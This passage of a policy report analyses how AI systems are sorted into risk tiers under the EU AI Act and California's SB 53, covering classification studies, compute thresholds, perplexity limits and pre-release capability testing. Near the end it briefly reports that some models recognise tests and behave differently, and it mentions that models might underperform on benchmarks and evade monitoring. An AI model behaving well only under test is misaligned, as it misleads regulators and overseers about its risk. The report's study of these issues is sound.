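Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. According to the draft, they must write down their reasons before the system goes on sale and register it in an EU database. National market surveillance authorities can overrule them and fine a provider who misclassified a system to escape the duties. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

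Registration helps the authorities only with providers who accept that their system is on the list. A provider who wrongly concludes that its system is not on the list will not register it under this rule, so the authorities have to discover the mistake some other way.

### When there is no single intended purpose

The test depends on the intended purpose, which authorities read from the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This works well for software that only filters CVs, but the maker of a general-purpose assistant may have no particular use in mind or may have hundreds.

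Under paragraph 12 of the draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly usable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, and the system as high-risk. This applies in particular where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

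Suppose one company sells the retailer's chatbot as "an assistant for any office task". Under paragraph 12 it is high-risk from the day it goes on sale, even if every customer uses it only to write advertisements, because the classification depends on intended purpose, not actual use. Another company sells the same software as a writing tool for marketing teams and excludes personnel decisions in all its materials, so its product is not high-risk. If the retailer then uses that product to rank CVs, the retailer has changed the intended purpose and takes on the legal duties of a provider. It would probably struggle to meet them, since it did not build the system and may know little about how it works.

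Dantas reports in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act* that providers of large models have objected to paragraph 12. They argue that a general model can do almost any task, so the rule would put almost all such models in the high-risk class. Dantas, a member of the Advisory Forum, which gives the Commission independent expertise on the Act, rejects this argument. Capability alone does not make a system high-risk under the paragraph, Dantas argues, because a provider can stay out of the class by genuinely limiting the system's uses. Dantas adds that developers already train their models to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, so they could block other uses too.

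Dantas is right about the text, but the comparison with bombs is less convincing. Very few people have a good reason to ask for bomb-making instructions, whereas job-seekers and recruiters both have good reasons to ask how well a CV fits a vacancy. It is often unclear from the request which of them is asking. A refusal strict enough to stop recruiters would also stop job-seekers, whose use the Commission does not class as high-risk.

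The draft does not clearly require such refusals. It calls for providers to describe any limits clearly, concretely and consistently across all their materials. A provider could therefore leave the high-risk class by rewriting its website, contracts and manuals without changing the software. Under paragraph 12, this strategic downgrading takes more work than adding a disclaimer, and the provider may lose customers who wanted the excluded uses. But responsibility then passes to customers, many of whom will not know that they have become providers.

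A company might split a recruitment tool into modules that each perform only a narrow task and would qualify for the exemption. Under the Commission's draft, the authorities assess the modules together as one system if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. The same principle covers AI agents that carry out a task through a chain of linked actions.

All of this is still provisional. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline (Duball 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*), and comments closed on 23 July. According to Secure Privacy (2026), a vendor's blog, the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year. As of early December, it does not appear to have published one. Even the final guidelines will not bind the courts.

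### 106 systems from company departments

In March 2023, before legislators had settled the text of the AI Act, the German industry initiative appliedAI classified 106 AI systems under the draft law and reported the results in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023). The systems came from a public library of examples for ordinary company departments, such as purchasing, marketing and customer service. The initiative and several partner companies had turned the rules into four questions: whether the product is an AI system, whether the law covers it, whether the law prohibits it, and whether it is high-risk. The classification drew on the drafts and amendments of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council.

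appliedAI classified 19 systems (18 percent) as high-risk, 44 (42 percent) as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited. It could not tell whether the other 42 (40 percent) were high-risk. The true share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18 to 58 percent.

The share of unclear cases varied by department. In human resources, nine of the ten systems were high-risk and one was unclear. In marketing and sales, 13 of 14 were low-risk and one was unclear. In accounting and finance, seven of ten were unclear. A law that sorts AI systems by use can evidently classify them clearly where its list of uses was written with a department in mind, as with recruitment, but much less clearly elsewhere.

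appliedAI traced the unclear cases to particular phrases in the draft law. It could not tell, for example, what counted as a "safety component" in a spread-out system such as a power grid. It also asked whether a company that searches its accounts for money laundering, because the law obliges it to, is acting "on behalf of" the police. The European Commission has since answered that question in its 2026 draft, where an accounting firm that does this acts on its own behalf and its system is not high-risk in the area of law enforcement. Part of the 40 percent was thus a shortage of guidance, and the figure would probably be lower today.

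The study also illustrates how the same wording can lead to different outcomes. appliedAI expected companies in doubt to choose the high-risk class to be safe, while its discussions with European institutions suggested that most of the unclear systems could count as low-risk. If companies do behave this way, harmless systems will carry heavy duties (a higher p) even though no authority has demanded it. The 106 classifications do not test this expectation, however, and appliedAI has a stake in the matter because it exists to speed up the use of AI in European industry.

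### 628 German startups

*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a larger 2026 study from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, classified the products of 628 German AI startups under the final Act. A language model with web search first collected descriptions of the products from public websites, which produced 2,451 uses of AI. Five other models then classified each use and gave their reasons. Each use received the class with the most votes, or the lower class in a tie. Two reviewers then independently checked each result, discussed it if either disagreed with the models, and overwrote it if they thought the models were wrong.

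The researchers could not classify 69 startups, even after looking at them by hand. Some descriptions contained too little information, and some products could fall into either class depending on the customer. For instance, a system that predicts battery condition might be high-risk if it performs a safety function in critical infrastructure. Software that predicts when a machine needs maintenance may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk in a wind turbine. The researchers concluded that a product does not always have the single intended purpose that the Act assumes.

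The other 559 startups fell into three classes:

| Class of the startup's riskiest use | Startups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 25.4% |
| Transparency duties | 147 | 26.3% |
| Low-risk | 270 | 48.3% |

The Institute's 25.4 percent is a share of companies, each classified by its riskiest application, while the Commission's 2021 estimate of 5 to 15 percent high-risk is a share of AI applications. The Institute presents its figure as well above the Commission's, but the two are not comparable. The startups had about four uses each. Assuming this number was similar in every class, 6 or 7 percent of all uses would be high-risk if each of the 142 high-risk startups had only one high-risk use, and about 25 percent would be if all of their uses were high-risk. The Institute's figure is therefore compatible with the Commission's estimate and also with a share well above it.

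The researchers ignored the Article 6(3) exemption because no guidance on it existed yet, so some of the 142 startups may be exempt, which would make the figure too high. The researchers also left out the 69 startups they could not classify. Including these would raise the share to 34 percent of the 628 if all were high-risk, or lower it to 23 percent if none were.

The study also allows a comparison of the models with the human reviewers. The models put 197 of the 559 startups (35 percent) in the high-risk class. The reviewers moved 55 of these down, 49 to low-risk and six to the transparency class, and moved none up into the high-risk class. The Institute calculates from this that the tool was 89.6 percent accurate, but that number only measures how often the reviewers accepted the models' answers.

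The reviewers saw the models' classifications before making their own, so they may have accepted some that they would not have chosen themselves. This may also explain why they found no high-risk startup that the models had missed. Such misses are the most worrying errors because the products escape the duties, and the review was weakest at finding them. A better design would have had the reviewers classify at least a sample without seeing the models' answers.

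The 111 startups that the Institute counted as generative AI companies are the most relevant to general-purpose models. Only 14 of them (12.6 percent) were high-risk, about half the share in the whole sample, and 66 (59.5 percent) had transparency duties. One reason may be that health and transport, two sectors with many high-risk startups, depend more on specialised AI. Another may be that descriptions of generative products are often broad and mention no listed use. If so, paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft, which appeared after the researchers had finished, could move some of these startups into the high-risk class unless they narrow what they offer.

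### What a high-risk classification costs

The cost of putting a harmless product in the high-risk class depends on what the duties cost, and the estimates are old and rough. In a 2021 study for the Commission, Renda and colleagues estimated that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to set up and maintain compliance for one product. The appliedAI Institute for Europe uses this estimate but warns that the cost is hard to predict and depends heavily on how the product is assessed before sale.

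The median startup in the Institute's sample had raised between €1.42 million and €2.42 million, depending on its risk class. Compliance for one product could therefore use 9 to 22 percent of the money such a startup had raised. The share may be lower, because the estimate predates the final Act and the simplified documentation that the EU now allows smaller firms. It may be higher for a startup whose product needs several assessments.

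Investors did not seem to distinguish much between the classes. High-risk startups had raised €7.16 million on average, compared with €5.66 million for low-risk startups and €8.73 million for those with transparency duties. But the funding data are from July 2024, before the Act entered into force, and a few very large investments dominate the averages. The data are therefore weak evidence of how investors will react once the duties apply.

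### Employees classifying their own systems

Engineers or product managers often have to classify their company's AI systems, and they know more about a system than an outside reviewer who has read its website. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) studied how such employees handle the task. The researchers built a web tool that asks questions based on the final Act and then assigns the system a class. Two legal experts checked the questions. The participants all worked for one global company with more than 100,000 employees.

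In the first round, 11 employees each classified a system from their own work while the researchers watched. The systems included a chatbot for cybersecurity questions and software that detects fights in video from trains. Several participants struggled with legal terms. "Safety component" was especially difficult because the Act defines it differently from the EU's machinery law, so someone who knew the machinery definition could pick the wrong answer without noticing. When asked about prohibited practices, some participants considered how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for, which often led them to the wrong class.

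Participants were more confident when their system had a clear purpose. Those whose systems had a broad range of functions or were still in development often struggled. This is the finding most relevant to general-purpose AI, but it comes from only 11 observed sessions.

In the second round, 67 employees used an improved version of the tool on their own. Of these, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of them named the question about Annex I, which asks whether one of the listed product laws covers the system and requires an outside check. To answer it, an engineer needs to know the scope and procedures of laws on subjects as different as machinery and medical devices. Participants valued having an expert to contact more than any other kind of help, although only about 9 percent clicked on the contact details.

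Self-reported difficulty is a poor guide to mistakes, because an employee can find every question easy and still choose the wrong class, as the confusion over "safety component" suggests. The share who reported difficulty, 21 of 67 (31 percent), could therefore be higher or lower than the share who chose the wrong class. The employees also volunteered through internal channels and worked for a company rich enough to build the tool, and a small firm's staff would probably find the task harder.

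### Errors, disagreement and danger

None of the three studies has a verified correct answer for each system, so none can give an error rate. Schnitzer and colleagues mention earlier work by Hanif and colleagues that used a draft of the Act to test how accurately people without legal training could classify systems, and treat it as early evidence that self-service classification is feasible. But at this stage accuracy can only be measured against expert opinion, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet and there are no precedents for borderline cases.

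Researchers could more easily measure disagreement between experts by giving several lawyers the same product descriptions, having them classify the products separately, and counting how often they chose the same class. In 2023 appliedAI asked whether different people would agree, and left the question for the EU institutions to consider. The appliedAI Institute for Europe had two reviewers but does not report how often they disagreed before they talked.

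A disagreement rate would set a minimum for the error rate even without an answer key. If two lawyers put the same product in different classes, and the law allows only one class, at least one of them is wrong, so their average error rate must be at least half their disagreement rate. If they disagree about 20 percent of products, their average error rate is at least 10 percent. The same reasoning applies to the startup study, where the models and the reviewers settled on different classes for 58 of the 559 startups, or about 10 percent. Their average error rate must be at least 5 percent, and it could be much higher, since they may also have agreed on the wrong class for other startups.

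High agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose that two lawyers each put a quarter of all products in the high-risk class. Even if they chose at random, they would agree on 62.5 percent of products, because both would say "high-risk" for 6.25 percent and "not high-risk" for 56.25 percent. If they actually agreed on 85 percent, they would have covered only 60 percent of the distance between chance and perfect agreement. (Statisticians call this measure Cohen's kappa, here 0.6.)

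An error rate for legal classes would still not measure f in the worked example, because even a lawyer who applies the test perfectly will put a dangerous product in the lower class if the lists omit its use. The care robots that worry Ebers, for example, could escape the strict duties this way.

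## Training compute as the dividing line

Many people who classify AI systems by use struggle to interpret terms such as "safety component". Training compute leaves much less to interpret, because the rules that apply to a model depend on a number its developer can calculate. The EU sets the threshold for its upper tier of general-purpose models at 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 applies to models above 10^26.

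### How to count operations

An operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A developer can calculate the number of operations in a training run from the hardware and the running time. Suppose a company uses 25,000 chips for 10^7 seconds (about 116 days), and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10^26 operations, which is California's threshold.

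The developer can also estimate training compute from the model's size and the amount of text used to train it. Language models process text in pieces called tokens, and training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, reports the same figure.

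Legislators had good reasons to choose training compute. A company has to reserve its chips before it starts training, so it can predict how much compute it will use months before release, when nobody yet knows how capable the model will be or who will use it. The total is also difficult to understate, because a large training run leaves records of chip purchases, rental contracts and electricity bills.

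Compute also tracked capability fairly well. Epoch AI cites the link between training compute and benchmark scores as one reason laws increasingly use compute thresholds. When EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act at the end of 2023, the leading model was GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations. A threshold of 10^25 operations put GPT-4 and its closest rivals in the upper tier and nearly all other models below it.

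### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 operations contains 33 models from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of them. Only four of the 33 were public at the end of 2023. The newest came out around May 2025, so the number at the end of 2026 is higher. Epoch AI also names 22 models that are probably below that threshold.

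Far fewer are above California's line of 10^26. Epoch AI gives a compute figure for 25 of the 33 models, and only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, exceed the line. Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 figure speculative. The other eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no figure, and some of them could also be above the line.

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so Epoch AI often has to estimate it. For some models, it plots benchmark scores against compute for other models whose compute is known, then reads off how much compute a model with a given score probably needed. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model in the wrong tier. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, below the EU threshold,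 but the method put it at 1.5 × 10^25, above it.

The evidence for Inflection-2.5 is even weaker. Its developer reported using 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 operations by Epoch AI's own estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI lists the model at 10^25 anyway, because it outperforms a predecessor that used that much. Such errors matter to an authority looking for providers that have not reported, but not to a provider that reports honestly, since it knows its own figure.

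The method is also partly circular. Estimating compute from benchmark scores assumes that the two go together, and a compute threshold depends on the same assumption. If developers learn to reach high scores with little compute, the method will place too many models above the line, and the count will make the threshold look more effective than it is. (Epoch AI reduces the problem by comparing models only with others that used compute efficiently.)

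*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects that the number of models above 10^25 operations will grow to between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. This may burden companies less than the model count suggests. The Future Society expected about ten companies in its top tier in 2023, close to the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list, and a company with eight models can reuse much of its security and testing work. The AI Office, however, would have to monitor each model.

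### Calls to move the EU threshold

Experts and EU governments have urged the European Commission to update the threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to doing so. Tens of models were then expected to pass it within months. The threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations after the July amendments.

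The Act's wording supports raising the compute threshold. The upper tier legally covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the best models of 2026 are far ahead of GPT-4. If the tier is meant for models at the frontier, the threshold should rise as the frontier advances.

But the tier also exists because of systemic risk, and a model does not become less dangerous when a better one appears. If a certain level of hacking skill is dangerous, the threshold should track the compute needed to reach that level, and so should fall as training methods improve. People who agree on every fact about compute can still want to move the threshold in opposite directions, depending on which purpose they have in mind.

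Raising the EU's threshold to California's 10^26 would move 23 of the 25 models with a compute figure out of the upper tier, including GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1-405B.

It would also release the French developer Mistral. Ebers repeated the accusation that France and Germany had lobbied for a line that would keep their start-ups below it. If that was the aim, it did not work for long, because Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large took 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train and Mistral Large 2 took 2.1 × 10^25. Both estimates are rough, and the first is very close to the line.

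### How fast capability gets cheaper

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. Epoch AI explains that researchers can estimate such a figure by combining the trend in leading models' capabilities with data on their training compute, then statistically separating the gains from more compute from the gains from better software.

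After two years at this rate, a developer needs 1/36 as much compute to match the same model (6 × 6 = 36). The table shows the compute needed to match a model that originally took 10^26 operations. It includes a slower and a faster rate because the sixfold figure is uncertain.

| Efficiency gain per year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
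| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Tenfold | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^23 |

At the sixfold rate, a model below the EU's line would match one just large enough for SB 53 after about 15 months. After two years, a developer still using 10^26 operations would get a model that would have taken 3.6 × 10^27 with the original methods. The sixfold rate is an average over many benchmarks, though, and the compute needed for the skills that matter for a cyberattack or a biological weapon may fall faster or slower.

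### Frontier models below California's line

Anthropic has since provided much more direct evidence. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations, and in many cases "considerably less". He added that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. If the same is true of other recent models, the sixfold figure probably understates how fast efficiency has improved.

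SB 53 might still cover these models if it counts compute that Kaplan left out. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". (In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards a model for good answers or successful actions.) So a model with 6 × 10^25 operations of initial training and 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would be above the line.

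But *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the company's figure already includes this later training. Most Claude models of 2026 are therefore not "frontier models" under California law, even though some were at the frontier. Anthropic has not said which models fall outside the definition. Another user in the same discussion guessed that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, used more than 10^26 operations and that several Opus models used less.

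Anthropic probably still counts as a "frontier developer", since one model above the line is enough. But most of the duties in SB 53, such as release reports and incident reports, apply only to models above the line. For models below it, incident reports are "encouraged, but not required". The definition of catastrophic risk also covers only frontier models, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations cannot pose a catastrophic risk in the legal sense, whatever it can do.

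In the law's opening findings, the Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be necessary. The findings don't mention the possibility that one of the largest developers might release frontier models below the compute threshold.

An analysis for the California Assembly lists several changes that narrowed the bill in response to opponents. Legislators excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and removed a provision letting the Attorney General make adjustments by regulation. The California Department of Technology must now send recommendations to the Legislature, which would have to change the law itself.

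California may come to rely less on its threshold of 10^26 operations. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), an expert-advised state report recommended on 18 November that the state set baseline standards for all AI developers, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. If legislators adopted these recommendations, models below the threshold would no longer be exempt from almost all obligations.

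### Avoidance and outdated models

Developers can deliberately avoid a compute threshold because they can raise a model's capability without adding to the compute that the law counts. However, there seems to be no documented case of a developer cutting a model's compute to escape a legal threshold. A model may also be below the threshold because its developer's methods improved, which is not necessarily avoidance.

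Kaplan's remark that many models used considerably less than 10^26 operations is weak evidence that Anthropic was not avoiding the threshold. A company that wanted only to escape SB 53 would do best to stop just below it, as in the earlier model of bunching. Outsiders could hardly detect bunching, because their estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average and cannot distinguish a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations from one trained with 1.1 × 10^25.

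Better training methods also leave some models above the line that no longer belong there. Training Inflection-2 took 10^25 operations in 2023. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a developer could match its capabilities three years later with about 5 × 10^22, half the amount at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. A model trained with as much compute as Inflection-2 is still presumed to have systemic risk unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise.

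Efficiency gains can therefore raise both f, the share of dangerous models that fall below the threshold, and p, the share of harmless models that fall above it. Lowering the threshold would reduce f and increase p, and raising it would do the opposite.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold is an easy first filter for choosing which models to examine with tests and expert judgement, not a measure of danger. The AI Act works partly like this, because providers of models above its threshold can argue that their model is harmless, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it.

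This deals well with the complaint about outdated models, since the second stage can release them, but it does little about dangerous models below the line, which may never reach that stage. Medical screening has the same problem. When a test misses a tumour, the patient goes home, so it is usually better to accept a fair number of false alarms and follow them up with a more accurate test.

A compute filter should therefore be low and trigger an inexpensive duty, such as running capability tests. Under the AI Act, crossing 10^25 operations triggers all the upper-tier duties at once, which makes a low threshold costly.

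Even a low filter would need regular adjustment. To keep covering the same level of capability, the EU would have to divide its threshold by six every year. The threshold would fall from 10^25 to 10^23 in about two years and seven months. Nearly every general-purpose model would then be in the upper tier, and the EU would in effect have uniform duties.

### Users and spending as replacements

The number of users does not depend on training methods. The AI Act's annex on designation presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. But, as Google objected in 2023, the figure is unknown before release, and a model that a company uses only internally has no customers. If a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run it without registering anywhere.

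Spending is harder to keep low, because frontier research is expensive even when individual models are not. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. In 2023 it spent $433 million. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, the run of 10^26 operations described above would cost about $140 million, a little more than Anthropic now spends on compute in a day.

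Much of that money presumably pays for serving customers. But the gap is so large that the $1 billion threshold for research spending in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause would very likely cover Anthropic, however much compute it used to train each model. They admit that the threshold would still miss a small developer with a cheap and dangerous model.

The amount of training that a dollar threshold allows can also change over time. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered some fine-tuned models if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million at average cloud prices. As chips get cheaper, a developer could run more training operations without reaching that amount. The bill would also have raised the threshold each year with inflation.

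Some proposals combine several measures. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists six criteria for a developer, including a valuation above $10 billion, annual AI research spending above $500 million, more than 500 employees in AI work, and training with more than 10^26 operations. It adds a requirement about the capabilities of the developer's systems. A company would find it harder to keep all six numbers low than just one, but an authority would have more figures to check.

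### Capability scores

A law could use a measure of capability instead of training compute. Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The best score grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before. This acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with developers' growing use of reinforcement learning. Compute thresholds did not change during that time, but a capability score would reflect the faster progress however developers achieved it.

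The scores are imprecise, however. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with an uncertainty range of about 151.5 to 158.4, so nobody could say with confidence whether it was above a legal threshold of 155. The score is also available only after training, and developers might have an incentive to do badly on the benchmarks.

Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal steps. One more point on a benchmark can be a small step or a large one, whereas each degree on a thermometer marks the same increase in temperature. This undermines claims that AI is improving exponentially, but it matters less for a legal threshold, which only has to rank models in the right order. A more serious problem for a threshold is that ranking models by general capability may give a different order from ranking them by danger.

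### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed another measure, perplexity, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers usually report its logarithm, also called loss, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.69 means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about one half on average.

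Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The limits would be an industry standard, but a legislator could use the same perplexity figure to define a tier.

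An important advantage of perplexity over compute is that it measures a result of training rather than the resources used, so better training methods do not make a fixed limit obsolete. Perplexity also responds quickly to change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5 and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

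OpenAI measured these models on a fixed set of material from its own codebase, which other developers do not have. Publishing the set would let outsiders check the numbers, but developers could then train on it and spoil the test, so an authority would need its own secret test material.

Perplexity per token is also hard to compare between companies, as Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same document equally well, with a total loss of 140. If one company's software splits the document into 200 tokens, its loss per token is 0.70. If the other company's software splits it into 250, its loss per token is 0.56, and that company would seem far past a limit of 0.68. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this particular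 problem.

Kaplan welcomed the proposal but raised three objections, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out. The most important is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses the reinforcement learning that follows. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Compute is a better measure in this respect because SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning towards its threshold.

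Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A developer could report a worse loss with almost no effort and without weakening its model. Compute is harder to manipulate this way, because the chips and electricity bills exist whatever the developer reports.

The remaining objection is that limiting pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A threshold can thus change how companies build AI as well as how much they build. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

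Pachocki never proposed using perplexity alone, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Kaplan would track perplexity together with a model's overall capability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. An authority could learn more about danger from any of the last three than from a count of operations, but all three require tests of a finished model, and the results are much more open to dispute.

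## Testing a model's risk before release

Compute is easy to count, but legislators mostly care about what a model can do. A regulator could instead test each model for dangerous abilities and assign its tier based on the results. The AI Act partly allows this, since the Commission can use test results when it moves a model from below the compute threshold into the upper tier. Google argued in 2023 that any extra tier should depend on tests. How well test-based tiers would work depends largely on how often the tests would miss a dangerous model (f in the worked example).

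### What a dangerous-capability test measures

In a dangerous-capability test, researchers give a model a task relevant to some severe harm and record how well it does. The simplest tests are exam questions, for instance on virology. In others, the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps to try to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer.

An uplift trial compares the results of people who attempt a task with a model's help to those of people who attempt it without. Anthropic ran one before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, asking participants to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the system card, the technical document Anthropic published with the model, participants who had only the internet scored 25 percent on average. Those who also had the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 percent, and those with Opus 4 scored 63 percent.

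METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced models, measures a more general ability. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, have a model attempt the same tasks, and calculate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which they call its 50 percent time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take people an hour, though it may need only a few minutes for each.

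All these tests measure ability under test conditions. Risk also depends on who gets access to the model, how well its safeguards work, and what the model does when nobody has asked it to do anything dangerous.

### Why a low score is weaker evidence than a high one

A model that breaks into a test computer has shown that it can, but one that fails may either lack the skill or have been given a poor prompt, too little time or the wrong tools by its testers. Testers try to draw out a model's full ability, which they call elicitation, but they have no reliable way of knowing when they have finished.

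The worked example had 10 dangerous models and 90 harmless ones. Suppose a test gives a high score to 7 of the dangerous models and 9 of the harmless ones. A harmless model might answer the exam questions well but be unable to guide anyone through the practical work. Of the 16 high-scoring models, 7 are dangerous, or 44 percent. Of the 84 low-scoring models, 3 are dangerous, or about 4 percent. Before the test, the odds that a model was dangerous were 1 to 9. A high score multiplies those odds by seven, while a low score only divides them by three.

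At these error rates, tiers with a baseline cost 398 and uniform strict duties cost 500, so the test is worth using. But a model's abilities can grow after release as users build better tools and write better prompts. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, the *International AI Safety Report* also attributes recent progress partly to "inference-time scaling", which lets a model spend more computing power on each answer and so improve without new training. If such improvements later made 3 of the 84 low-scoring models dangerous, tiers with a baseline would cost 578 and uniform strict duties 530. A single test before release would then be worse than not sorting models at all, unless the regulator tested them again.

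Some models can also tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic acknowledges that this awareness may be more common, and its models' covert capabilities stronger, than it believes. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will appear safer than it is, and a regulator relying on its score could place it in too low a risk tier.

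Scores also depend on the wording of the test. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites experiments by Stanovsky and colleagues, who made small changes to harmful requests without changing their meaning. Leading language models switched between refusing and complying at rates of 5 to 20 percent. Levy and Perl conclude that regulators who rely on benchmarks can certify unsafe systems. They want authorities to set a maximum probability of failure and require evidence that a system stays below it, as aviation regulators do. For flight control, the limit is one failure in a billion hours.

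That would make a tier's boundary much clearer, but ruling out rare failures takes many tests. If a system passes n randomly chosen tests without failing, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean tests, and showing one below one in a billion takes about 3 billion. The result applies only to situations like the ones sampled. Levy and Perl demonstrate their method on an automatic braking system, which has a limited range of situations, but nobody can list all the situations in which people will use a general-purpose model. The method also does not cover deliberate attacks, which cause much of the worry about such models.

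### The state of testing in 2026

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) finds that reliable safety testing before release "has become harder to conduct" (quoted in Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*). More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated members of its advisory panel. It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. This gap can lead to errors in both directions. For example, a high score may overstate what a model can do outside the test.

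Tests of a model's capabilities can saturate, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether a model can automate AI research have saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Because a saturated test can't show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the company must either build harder tests or rely on more subjective evidence, such as asking its staff how much the model helps them.

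METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company rated the risk of a catastrophe from AI-automated research as "very low". METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since, but would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. It thought Anthropic's staff survey had too few participants and overly coarse questions, and it found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

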